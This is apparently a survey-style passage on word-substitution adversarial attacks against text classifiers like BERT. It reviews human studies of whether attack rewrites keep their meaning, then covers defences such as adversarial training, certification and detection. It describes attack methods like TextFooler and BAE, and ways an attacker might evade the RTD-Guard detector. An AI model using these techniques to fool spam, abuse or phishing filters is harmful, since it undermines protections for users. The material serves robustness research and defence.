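Most of the rewrites that attacks find lose some of the original meaning, but many keep the correct label, especially when the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative. Results for the same attack range from very good to very poor because researchers have asked the people judging the rewrites different questions.

### Small studies and a misleading question

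Researchers who propose an attack often check its output with human readers, but few have used many readers. Jin and colleagues state that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the category people would assign to the text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, counted the participants in such studies and found two for TextFooler, three each for BERT-Attack and BAE, six for PWWS, and 20 for the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

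Some of these studies asked people how "similar" the two texts were. Morris and colleagues object that two sentences can seem similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the sentence's 13 words stayed the same, so a reader could fairly call the versions similar.

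Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 meaning "not sure". They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well short of that minimum, although the attacks were supposed to preserve meaning. These averages don't show what share of the rewrites were valid, since 3.28 could come from a mixture of very good and very bad ones.

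### The same attack with stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. Their version, TFAdjusted, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. It also rejects any rewrite in which LanguageTool finds a new grammatical error. The table gives the results against BERT. Readers rated only the reviews.

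| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

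Removing the limit on word similarity made the most difference, raising the success rate on the short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check to 11.6%.

TextFooler had seemed a stronger attack than genetic search because its constraints were looser. Under the same strict limits, genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of the short reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 10.6%, though genetic search needed over 160 times as many queries.

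These low success rates don't prove that BERT handles nearly all valid rewrites correctly, because a strict threshold also rejects good synonyms, which left the attack fewer valid rewrites to try. Chiang and Lee also found that the TFAdjusted rewrites that passed often just replaced a word with another form of the same word, which made the sentence ungrammatical. Counter-fitted embeddings tend to place such forms closer to the original word than they place its true synonyms, so a higher threshold favours them. LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors.

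Some of these small changes are still good evidence of a flaw in the classifier. TFAdjusted changed BERT's prediction by replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Hardly any reader would think the reviewer's opinion had changed.

### How many replacements are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 news texts to fool BERT. PWWS gets its candidates from WordNet, so nearly all the new words were synonyms of the old ones in some sense. A program identified the sense each original word had in its sentence. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms in that sense, while 75% were synonyms in a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

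They also classified the 30 likeliest candidates from each of three other sources. The table gives the average number of each kind.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the word | Opposite | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT infilling | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT reconstruction | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

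About one in 30 counter-fitted neighbours was a WordNet synonym, and usually for the wrong sense.

The attacks' filters don't reliably remove bad candidates. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with synonyms of the right sense, synonyms of the wrong sense or opposites, the sentence similarity score fell by about the same amount in all three cases. Even with up to ten random common words inserted, the score stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher, and many attacks set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower.

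PWWS changed an average of 6.4 words per text. If each replacement keeps the meaning with probability p, and errors are independent, six replacements all keep it with probability p⁶.

| Share of replacements that are right | Chance that all six are right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

If 20% of replacements were good, only about one text in 16,000 would have six good ones. Errors probably cluster in difficult texts, which would make the true figure higher, but an attack that changes six words clearly needs very reliable synonyms. For all six to be right in 90% of texts, 98.3% of replacements would have to be right.

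The 20% figure is probably too low, because good replacements can end up in the "wrong sense" group. Programs often choose the wrong sense of a word, and WordNet divides many words into senses so close that a synonym of one also suits another. Nobody checked the program's choices, so the size of this error is unknown.

Chiang and Lee's counts of candidates put many acceptable near-synonyms in the last column with the unrelated words, because WordNet leaves them out. They argue that a word outside WordNet's list is unlikely to preserve the meaning, but they didn't ask people to rate the words in that column. Examples such as "appliance" for "team" suggest that most are bad substitutes.

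In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge individual word substitutions made by four attacks on BERT. They combined these judgements with a probability calculation and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. As the table shows, such figures are easy to reach if one bad substitution is enough to count the whole text as having lost its meaning. That standard is more appropriate for a contract than for a long film review, where a reader can ignore an odd word.

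### When the label survives

Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 people original and altered reviews, without saying which were which, and asked whether each was positive or negative. The altered reviews came from nine attacks on a DistilBERT classifier. Readers gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews.

The researchers conclude that people would put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. Results varied widely between attacks, and they follow the source of the replacement words closely:

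| Source of candidates | Attack | Correctly labelled by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | IGA | 87.5% |
| Counter-fitted neighbours | Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| Counter-fitted neighbours | TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Counter-fitted neighbours | FGA | 84.2% |
| WordNet | PWWS | 74.8% |
| HowNet, a database of units of meaning | PSO | 63.5% |
| Masked language model | BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
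| Masked language model | BAE | 55.4% |
| Masked language model | CLARE | 55.4% |

For the four attacks that use counter-fitted neighbours, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. This makes sense because counter-fitting moves the vectors of opposites apart, which makes these attacks less likely to swap a word for its opposite, the quickest way to reverse a review. With BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than guessing, so a changed prediction on these texts is often not an error.

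TextFooler therefore does well on sentiment even though its rewrites got a mediocre rating for meaning. "A baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" is an extreme case, but many milder changes leave the reviewer's opinion recognisable while changing what they said about the film.

A small change in wording can also change the label. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) give the example of replacing "good" with "tolerable", which can turn praise into criticism. They argue that only people can judge whether the label still applies. They tried to automate a related check, but a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English approved sentences that were close to word salad. They also found that rewrites became less fluent and less similar to the originals as they tuned the attacks to fool the classifier more often.

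### People as attackers

Algorithms produce many bad rewrites, and people might do better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing single words in film reviews. The workers practised first. They had to keep the meaning and grammar intact, and could not add or delete words. The interface showed them the classifier's new answer and confidence after each change, and highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier.

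The researchers ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews, then had other people rate the sentiment and naturalness of all the results. The table's third column is the product of the first two. It is approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral.

| Attacker | Changed the classifier's answer | Of those, kept the sentiment | Both | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
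| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

(The query counts cover only successful rewrites that kept the sentiment. SememePSO is the attack called PSO in the previous table.)

People kept the sentiment less often than any of the algorithms did, and their successful rewrites were not clearly more or less natural than the algorithms'. They needed far fewer queries, although that count excludes the queries used to highlight important words. While practising, when they did not have to preserve meaning or grammar, the workers succeeded on 86% of reviews. Researchers with NLP experience did even worse than the crowdworkers on the full task.

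One reason may be that the workers could see the classifier's confidence fall but had no measure of how much they had changed the review. They may have been tempted to keep making the review more positive until the classifier's answer changed. The algorithms could also try hundreds of replacements for every review, which no person can do.

The study does show that attacks can preserve the label. One reviewer called a film "one of the dullest" ever. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest", TextFooler changed it to "neatest", and SememePSO to "deepest". Each version fooled the classifier, but people who read the whole review still rated it very negative because the rest of the text made the opinion obvious.

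These are real adversarial examples but not valid rewrites, since "neatest" doesn't mean "dullest". They are good evidence that the classifier relied too heavily on one word, but they do little to show that synonyms confuse it.

Mozes and colleagues suggest letting attackers change phrases instead of single words. Someone rewording "one of the dullest movies I've ever seen" would more naturally write "few films have bored me so much" than look for a one-word substitute for "dullest".

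### What a benchmark threw away

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set from the output of several attacks, covering sentiment, duplicate questions and three entailment tasks. They discarded about 90% of the altered texts, and they report in their summary that around 90% either changed the meaning or misled human readers.

Their breakdown doesn't support such a high figure. Automatic filters first removed the 60% to 80% of texts that fooled only some of three classifiers or had more than 15% of their words changed. Five people then labelled each remaining text. The researchers discarded 30% to 40% of these because fewer than four people agreed, and 20% to 30% because the agreed label differed from the original. So 30% to 50% of the texts that people read passed.

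Even that range may not apply to attacks in general. If a rewrite reverses the correct label, three good classifiers will all change their answers, so the first filter probably raised the share of invalid rewrites. The limit on changed words would have lowered it.

Readers often disagreed about the sentiment of the altered texts. Their agreement averaged 0.26 before the filtering, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Qualified workers had reached 0.74 on unaltered sentences. Many of the rewrites were apparently too muddled to have a clear label, so a classifier can't reasonably be called wrong about them.

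Some invalid rewrites passed all the filters. In one pair of questions, the first is about learning mixed martial arts (MMA) at 26 and the second is about learning it at 24, so they are not duplicates. An attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean the same thing, but the benchmark still labels them as different and counts the classifier's answer of "duplicate" as an error.

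### Which changes readers notice

A rewrite can keep the label and still look altered to readers. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives the figure for the original reviews in that study as 21.4%. Stricter limits on the rewriting make alterations harder to spot. When Morris and colleagues mixed original and altered film reviews, readers told them apart 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with the stricter TFAdjusted, where guessing would give 50%.

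Tonni and colleagues showed readers TextFooler's rewrites next to the originals, with the changed words highlighted. The readers scored each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.94 for film reviews and 2.82 for customer reviews from Trustpilot. Only 17% of the film reviews and 10% of the customer reviews scored 1.

The researchers suspected that altered names, words in the wrong grammatical form and foreign words were especially bad. Altered names had the worst average score, 3.12. In one customer review, cables "from the us and china" became yarn "from the us and porcelain". Words in the wrong grammatical form averaged 2.84 and foreign words 2.78, both close to the overall average, but only 22 texts had foreign words. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, so most of what readers disliked must have been something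 else, presumably ordinary bad synonyms.

Tonni and colleagues then added rules against all three. They applied the new version to the 449 customer reviews whose earlier rewrites had scored 4 or 5, and readers gave 247 of the results a better score. The overall average improved from 2.82 to 2.54 (lower is better). However, the researchers kept the old rewrite unless the new one scored better, so the average could not get worse. Some improvement would also be likely if other people had scored the same bad rewrites again, because readers often disagreed. Leaving names alone is still sensible, but this comparison doesn't show how much it helps.

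### Does an attacker need good text?

Morris and colleagues accept that some attackers need fewer or looser constraints than others. A spammer doesn't need a reworded message to mean exactly what the original did, as long as people still understand the offer and follow the link. The message is still spam, so a filter that lets it through has made a mistake. If only a program will read a text, the attacker may not care whether it is fluent.

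Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that most harmful text is aimed at people, so it must convince them as well as fool the classifier. A phishing email in strange English may get past the filter and then fail to trick anyone. In their example, an attack got a fake news story past a detector by changing the names in it, including one to "Donald Hobo", but few readers would take the altered story seriously.

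Both arguments are right about some attackers, so what a tester should ask human readers depends on the purpose of the test. For a spam filter, the tester should ask whether the altered message would still work as spam. If it would, a high success rate could be a serious warning even when the rewrites are clumsy. A claim that a classifier doesn't understand synonyms requires readers to confirm that the new words mean the same as the old ones, and by that standard most published success rates are far too high.

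The argument about purpose doesn't justify a rewrite that defeats the attacker's aim. If an attack turns an insult into a compliment, a filter for abusive messages correctly lets the new message through.

### The rewrites most likely to survive

A rewrite is most likely to keep the original meaning when it changes one or two words and uses synonyms that suit the sentence. Mozes and colleagues also found that rewrites tended to sound less natural as the share of replaced words rose, though the correlation was modest (−0.31).

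Long texts keep their label more easily than short ones, because the unchanged words still show what the writer thought. In that study, which used long film reviews, 82% of BAE's successful rewrites kept their sentiment. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which included one-sentence reviews, readers correctly labelled only 55.4% of BAE's rewrites. Text length may help explain this gap, but the studies also used different classifiers and ways of scoring.

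Whether a rewrite keeps its correct label also depends on the task. A review can lose several details and still be negative, but changing one detail in a question can stop it from being a duplicate. After all the filtering by Wang and colleagues, 9.4% of TextFooler's successful rewrites remained for sentiment, 3.5% for duplicate questions and 2.5% for the largest entailment task.

For sentiment classification, substitutes taken from neighbours in counter-fitted word embeddings are safer than those suggested by a masked language model. Small grammatical changes, such as "film" to "films", usually keep the meaning, but they can introduce errors and are a poor test of how well a classifier handles synonyms.

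Misspellings, which this section does not count as rewrites, often preserve meaning better than synonyms do because readers can recover the intended word. Before Wang and colleagues filtered the examples, readers' agreement on sentiment was 0.50 for TextBugger, which misspells words, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

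## Making a classifier withstand rewrites

When valid rewrites change a classifier's answers, the simplest fix is to add rewrites to its training set, as in ordinary augmentation. Random rewrites give only limited protection. Jia and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, and a version of the genetic attack cut its accuracy to 7.9%. Adding four random rewrites of each review to the training set raised accuracy under attack only to 35.2%, and even 64 per review did not produce high accuracy.

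Training on random rewrites gives a classifier little protection on longer texts, mostly because they have so many possible versions. A review with ten replaceable words and nine options for each, counting the original word, has 9¹⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion. If one version in 10,000 fools the classifier, an attacker has almost 350,000 to find, but four random versions have only a 0.04% chance of including one. Random rewrites work better on short texts, which have fewer versions. On SNLI, an entailment task in which the attack could change only one short sentence, training on them raised accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 68.5%.

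### Training on successful attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the classifier during training and adds the rewrites that fool it, with their original labels. The aim is to find the parameters θ that give

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Here B(x) is the set of permitted rewrites of x, and the loss L measures how wrong the classifier is about the label y. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst rewrite an attacker could choose, and the outer minimum corresponds to training the classifier to reduce that loss. No program can check billions of rewrites to find the true maximum, so developers use the worst rewrite that an attack finds.

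Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, turned this into a practical procedure called A2T, short for "Attacking to Training":

1. Train the classifier for one epoch on the original texts.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack the classifier on one text after another, until the successful rewrites amount to 20% of the training set or the texts run out.
3. Train for an epoch on the originals and the successful rewrites, giving equal weight to the loss on each kind.
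4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, attacking the updated classifier each time.

The repetition matters because training removes some weaknesses and may create others. Raising the share of rewrites above 20% did not make the classifier more robust, so keeping it at 20% also saves time.

Generating the attacks takes up most of the computation. TextFooler runs the classifier once per word just to rank the words. A2T ranks them using the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the numbers in each word's embedding changed slightly. This takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole text. A2T also checks sentence similarity with a smaller model that needs a tenth of the memory. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. At those speeds, attacking all 20,000 training reviews once would take about 33 hours with A2T and 96 with TextFooler.

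The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after this training.

| Attack | Long reviews (IMDB), ordinary training | Long reviews, A2T training | One-sentence reviews (MR), ordinary training | One-sentence reviews, A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| PSO | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
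| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |

Adding a similar number of back-translations lowered A2T's success on the long reviews only to 33.1%, so choosing rewrites that fool the classifier helps. On the same reviews, training with A2T protected almost as well against PSO as against A2T, but much less against BAE, TextFooler and PWWS. On one-sentence reviews, those three attacks succeeded almost as often as they did without the training. A2T's constraints are strict, so the classifier was trained mainly on mild substitutions. TextFooler and BAE make looser ones, and some of their successes on short reviews probably changed the meaning.

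Yoo and Qi also collected TextFooler rewrites that had fooled the ordinary BERT classifier and tested the A2T-trained classifier on them. It classified 94.0% of the rewritten long reviews correctly, but when TextFooler attacked it directly, the attack succeeded 66.0% of the time. Old adversarial examples are therefore a poor test of a new defence, because a real attacker would search for new ones.

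### When the training examples are wrong

Adversarial training assumes that rewrites keep their labels. If an attack turns praise into criticism, the developer trains the classifier to call criticism positive. Yoo and Qi tested a variant of A2T that took replacement words from BERT instead of counter-fitted embeddings. Training with this variant lowered accuracy on unaltered SNLI pairs from 90.3% to 87.9%, while the original A2T left it almost unchanged at 90.2%. On IMDB, the variant lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and the original raised it by 0.5. The variant probably did worse because more of BERT's suggestions change the meaning.

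Morris and colleagues also found that training on TextFooler's rewrites lowered accuracy, but training on rewrites from TFAdjusted, their version of TextFooler with stricter constraints, did not.

Wrong labels also distort robustness measurements, because a classifier that keeps its prediction when a rewrite reverses the meaning appears more robust than one that correctly changes it. Yoo and Qi suspect this is why RoBERTa, usually the better model, seemed more vulnerable than BERT to the variant that used BERT's suggestions.

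### Covering every listed substitution

Even a long attack can miss the rewrite that would have worked. A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the correct answer for every text in a defined set. For word substitution, the set is

B(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ is in S(xᵢ) for every position i},

where S(xᵢ) contains the i-th word and its permitted replacements. Multiplying the sizes of these lists gives the number of texts. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight counter-fitted neighbours per word, and used a language model to remove implausible ones during testing. The median IMDB review still had 10³¹ versions, and the largest number for any review was 10²⁷¹.

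Giving all neighbouring words the same embedding would prevent swaps between them from changing the classifier's output, but it would also merge words with very different meanings, because chains of neighbours connect them. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would merge into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They instead used interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a range that contains the classifier's output for every permitted text. In an invented example, a tiny classifier represents each word by two numbers, a and b, adds up the numbers for the words in a review, and calculates the score 2a − b from the totals. A score above 0 means "positive". In the review "superb film", "superb" may be replaced by "great" or "fine", and "film" by "movie".

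| Word | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| great | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| fine | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| movie | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The original review has a = 1.0 and b = 0.5, so its score is 1.5. To cover all six versions, IBP records only the lowest and highest value of each number:

- The first word has a between 0.4 and 0.9, and b between 0.0 and 0.2.
- The second word has a between 0.1 and 0.2, and b between 0.3 and 0.4.
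- Their sum has a between 0.5 and 1.1, and b between 0.3 and 0.6.

The score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4. The highest possible score is 2 × 1.1 − 0.3 = 1.9. The whole range is above 0, so the classifier labels every version positive.

The range is wider than necessary. The lowest score of any real version is 0.7, for "fine film". IBP reached 0.4 by combining the a value of "fine film" with the b value of "superb movie", but no version has both values. If the classifier required a score above 0.5 for "positive", IBP could not certify the review, even though all six versions would pass.

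A real network repeats this calculation through many layers. For a weighted sum z = Σ wⱼxⱼ, where each xⱼ lies between ℓⱼ and uⱼ, the lowest possible value is

Σ wⱼℓⱼ over the positive weights + Σ wⱼuⱼ over the negative weights.

IBP computes the highest value by swapping ℓ and u. For an increasing function, it applies the function to both ends of the range. The amount of computation therefore grows with the size of the network and the total number of replacement words, not with the number of possible texts.

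The ranges are usually too wide to be useful unless training keeps them narrow. Jia and colleagues minimised

(1 − κ) · L + κ · U,

where L is the ordinary loss, U is the highest loss that IBP allows for any permitted rewrite, and κ sets the balance. They started with narrow ranges around the original words and widened them gradually. These are the results for the convolutional network on IMDB:

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
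|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random rewrites | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that the network classifies correctly in every permitted version must lie between the two figures in each row. For IBP training, the figures are less than a percentage point apart. With random rewrites, the share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, since the attack may have missed some versions that the network misclassifies and the IBP range may be too wide.

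IBP training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each epoch took two to four times as long. But certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. The method does not suit large models, because the ranges widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too loose to use with BERT.

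### A vote over random substitutions

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for BERT because it needs only the classifier's predictions. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces the words of a text at random many times, classifies each version, and returns the most common prediction. The certificate applies to this combined prediction, not to a single run of the classifier.

The method works because two texts that differ by synonyms produce nearly the same random versions. Each word w has a set of random replacements, P(w). If P("film") and P("movie") share 95% of their words, then changing "film" to "movie" can affect at most 5% of the random versions. For a whole text, let q_w be the smallest overlap between P(w) and the set of any permitted synonym of w. The share of votes for any label can change by at most

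q = 1 − (the product of q_w over all the words).

In the worst case, the correct label loses q and the second-place label gains q, so the correct label still wins if its original lead is more than 2q.

Suppose ten words each have an overlap of 0.99 and the rest have complete overlap. Then q = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, and a lead of 0.2 is enough. If the ten overlaps are 0.95 instead, q rises to 0.40 and the lead must exceed 0.80. With two labels, the winning label then needs just over 90% of the votes. To keep the overlaps high, Ye and colleagues linked synonyms into groups and gave every word in a small group the same set. For larger groups, they used the nearest words, up to K.

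| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

These figures are for a convolutional network on IMDB. Larger sets overlap more but also introduce less suitable replacements, until too little of the review's meaning is left to classify it. Certified accuracy reached 87.35% with BERT. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT without smoothing from 91% to 20.1%.

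A developer has to estimate the votes from a sample, so the certificate has a small, chosen risk of error. Voting also multiplies the computation needed for each classification. Its effect on accuracy for unaltered texts may be larger in other tests. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 96% to 82%.

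### Limiting how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train a network to respond less to small changes in its input. A growth bound matrix M gives the greatest possible sensitivity of each output to each input:

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every possible input x.

If the inputs change by δ, output i changes by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. For example, if an output has sensitivities of at most 0.5 and 2 to two inputs, and the inputs change by 0.2 and 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. During training, Bouri and Saoud minimise (1 − β) times the ordinary loss plus β times the sum of the entries in M.

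The next table shows the accuracy of a BiLSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on IMDB.

| Training | Unaltered | Under PWWS | Under the genetic attack | Under PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Growth bound matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

The method avoided IBP's loss of accuracy and took 25 seconds per epoch, compared with almost five minutes. It raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 10.3% to 90.6%. It helped S4, a newer network design, less. S4's accuracy was 88.1% with ordinary training and no attack, but only 42.6% to 52.6% with the defence under three attacks.

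The 84.3% in the table is accuracy under one attack, although Bouri and Saoud call it certified accuracy. The matrix could be used to certify a text if the greatest possible change were smaller than the classifier's lead for the correct label. Certified accuracy would be the share of texts that meet this condition, which the table doesn't report. The attack results also need caution because TextFooler and PWWS choose words by how much they change the classifier's confidence. The training deliberately makes those changes small, so the attacks may miss bad rewrites.

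### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the listed synonyms. If the list for "saves" contains "rescues" but not "redeems", the certificate doesn't guarantee that the label will stay the same with "redeems". The review "The plot is slow, but the acting saves the film" could be certified against thousands of substitutions and still get a different label when someone moves the second clause to the front. IBP and SAFER, as described here, don't cover added or deleted words either.

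The certificate covers only listed synonyms, but attackers can use any words they like. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, a SAFER-trained BERT was right only 9.5% of the time under TextFooler, far below the certified accuracy of 87.35%. Two differences could explain the gap, and either would put the attack outside the certificate. TextFooler accepts more distant neighbours than Ye and colleagues listed. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was also 93.5%, higher than one would expect from a vote over altered texts, so the test may have run the classifier without the vote.

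A synonym list can also contain wrong entries. If it gives "tolerable" as a synonym for "good", the certificate guarantees that replacing "good" with "tolerable" will not change the classifier's prediction, even though a reader would notice the difference. Certified accuracy can therefore rise because a classifier has become less sensitive to differences in meaning. Certified accuracies are comparable only if they are measured with the same texts, synonym lists and limit on changed words.

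### Detecting altered texts

A developer can also leave the classifier alone and look for signs of tampering in the texts it receives. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model that learned from billions of words by guessing which ones another model had replaced. This is close to the task of finding the words an attack has changed, so ELECTRA needs no further training. The detector works as follows:

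1. ELECTRA estimates how likely it is that each word or piece of a word is a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious ones.
3. It runs the classifier on the text before and after masking, and raises an alarm if the confidence in the first answer has changed by more than about 0.3.

In one news story, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news. ELECTRA detected the new words, and masking them changed the label back to science and technology, with 96% confidence. Masking words in an unaltered story usually has little effect, because the remaining words still show the topic.

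An older approach normalises the input by replacing unusual words with common ones before classification. This can undo an attack's changes, because attacks often choose rare synonyms. One such method, FGWS, uses frequent synonyms as the replacements and flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its original prediction falls. The table shows the share of altered IMDB reviews that each detector caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of unaltered reviews.

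| Attack | RTD-Guard | FGWS |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98.5% | 84.6% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 88.2% |
| BAE | 98.0% | 62.1% |
| TFAdjusted | 96.3% | 72.6% |

FGWS does worst against BAE because BERT's substitutes tend to be common words. Normalising can also damage texts that haven't been attacked. If a reviewer chooses a rare word for its exact meaning, normalising may replace it with a common synonym for the wrong sense, so the classifier judges a text with a different meaning.

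A false alarm rate of 10% is high for most services. If a website receives 100,000 reviews, 100 of them adversarial, a detector that catches 98% of the adversarial reviews raises 98 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but not if a person has to read every flagged review. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) also shows that an attacker can deliberately trigger false alarms while the classifier's prediction stays correct, although an extra check on the classifier's confidence reduced the problem.

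RTD-Guard needs a version of ELECTRA for the language of the text, and the attackers in these tests were not trying to avoid it. Most attacks stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes, which leaves its confidence in the new answer low and easy to shift. An attacker who kept going until the confidence was high, or who chose only words that ELECTRA would not flag, would probably be harder to catch. A fluent paraphrase of the whole text may contain no suspicious words.

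### Ignoring synonyms and noticing opposites

The most serious objection to robust training is that a classifier can learn to ignore word changes in general. It would then resist synonym attacks but also miss a change from "the acting saves the film" to "the acting ruins the film".

Chen and colleagues tested this on MNLI, an entailment task, and on pairs of possibly duplicate questions. They chose these tasks because replacing one word with its opposite often changes the correct label. The synonym attack succeeded if the classifier changed its answer. The antonym attack replaced a single word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. These are the results for BERT:

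| Training | Synonym attack, MNLI | Antonym attack, MNLI | Synonym attack, questions | Antonym attack, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| On synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER training made BERT much more resistant to synonym substitution but somewhat worse at detecting antonyms. The antonym attack's success rate on MNLI rose more for RoBERTa, from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered pairs hardly changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy and resistance to synonyms would have missed the decline in antonym detection.

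The trade-off isn't inevitable. A2T left the antonym rate on MNLI almost unchanged. On the questions, it lowered the rate for BERT but raised it slightly for RoBERTa. A2T trains on a limited number of successful attacks, while SAFER replaces words at random throughout training. Faulty synonym lists may also contribute. Chen and colleagues took synonyms from neighbours in GloVe, which can include opposites unless the vectors are counter-fitted first. Training on such a list would directly teach the classifier that swapping some words for their opposites doesn't change the label.

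The antonym rates are also too high in absolute terms, because some swaps leave the correct label unchanged. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still entails a suggestion of outdoor activities if "bad" replaces "great". A classifier that keeps its answer is right but still counts as fooled. This affects every row of the table, so it can't easily explain the differences between rows.

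Chen and colleagues' remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses both kinds of pair. For each training text x, a program makes one version with synonyms, x_s, and one with an antonym, x_a. The better of its two forms adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

Here d is the distance between the classifier's internal representations of two texts, and m is the required margin, which the researchers set to 1. If the synonym version is 0.1 away and the antonym version 0.6 away, the penalty is 0.1 + 1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Training reduces the penalty by pulling the synonym version closer and pushing the antonym version away.

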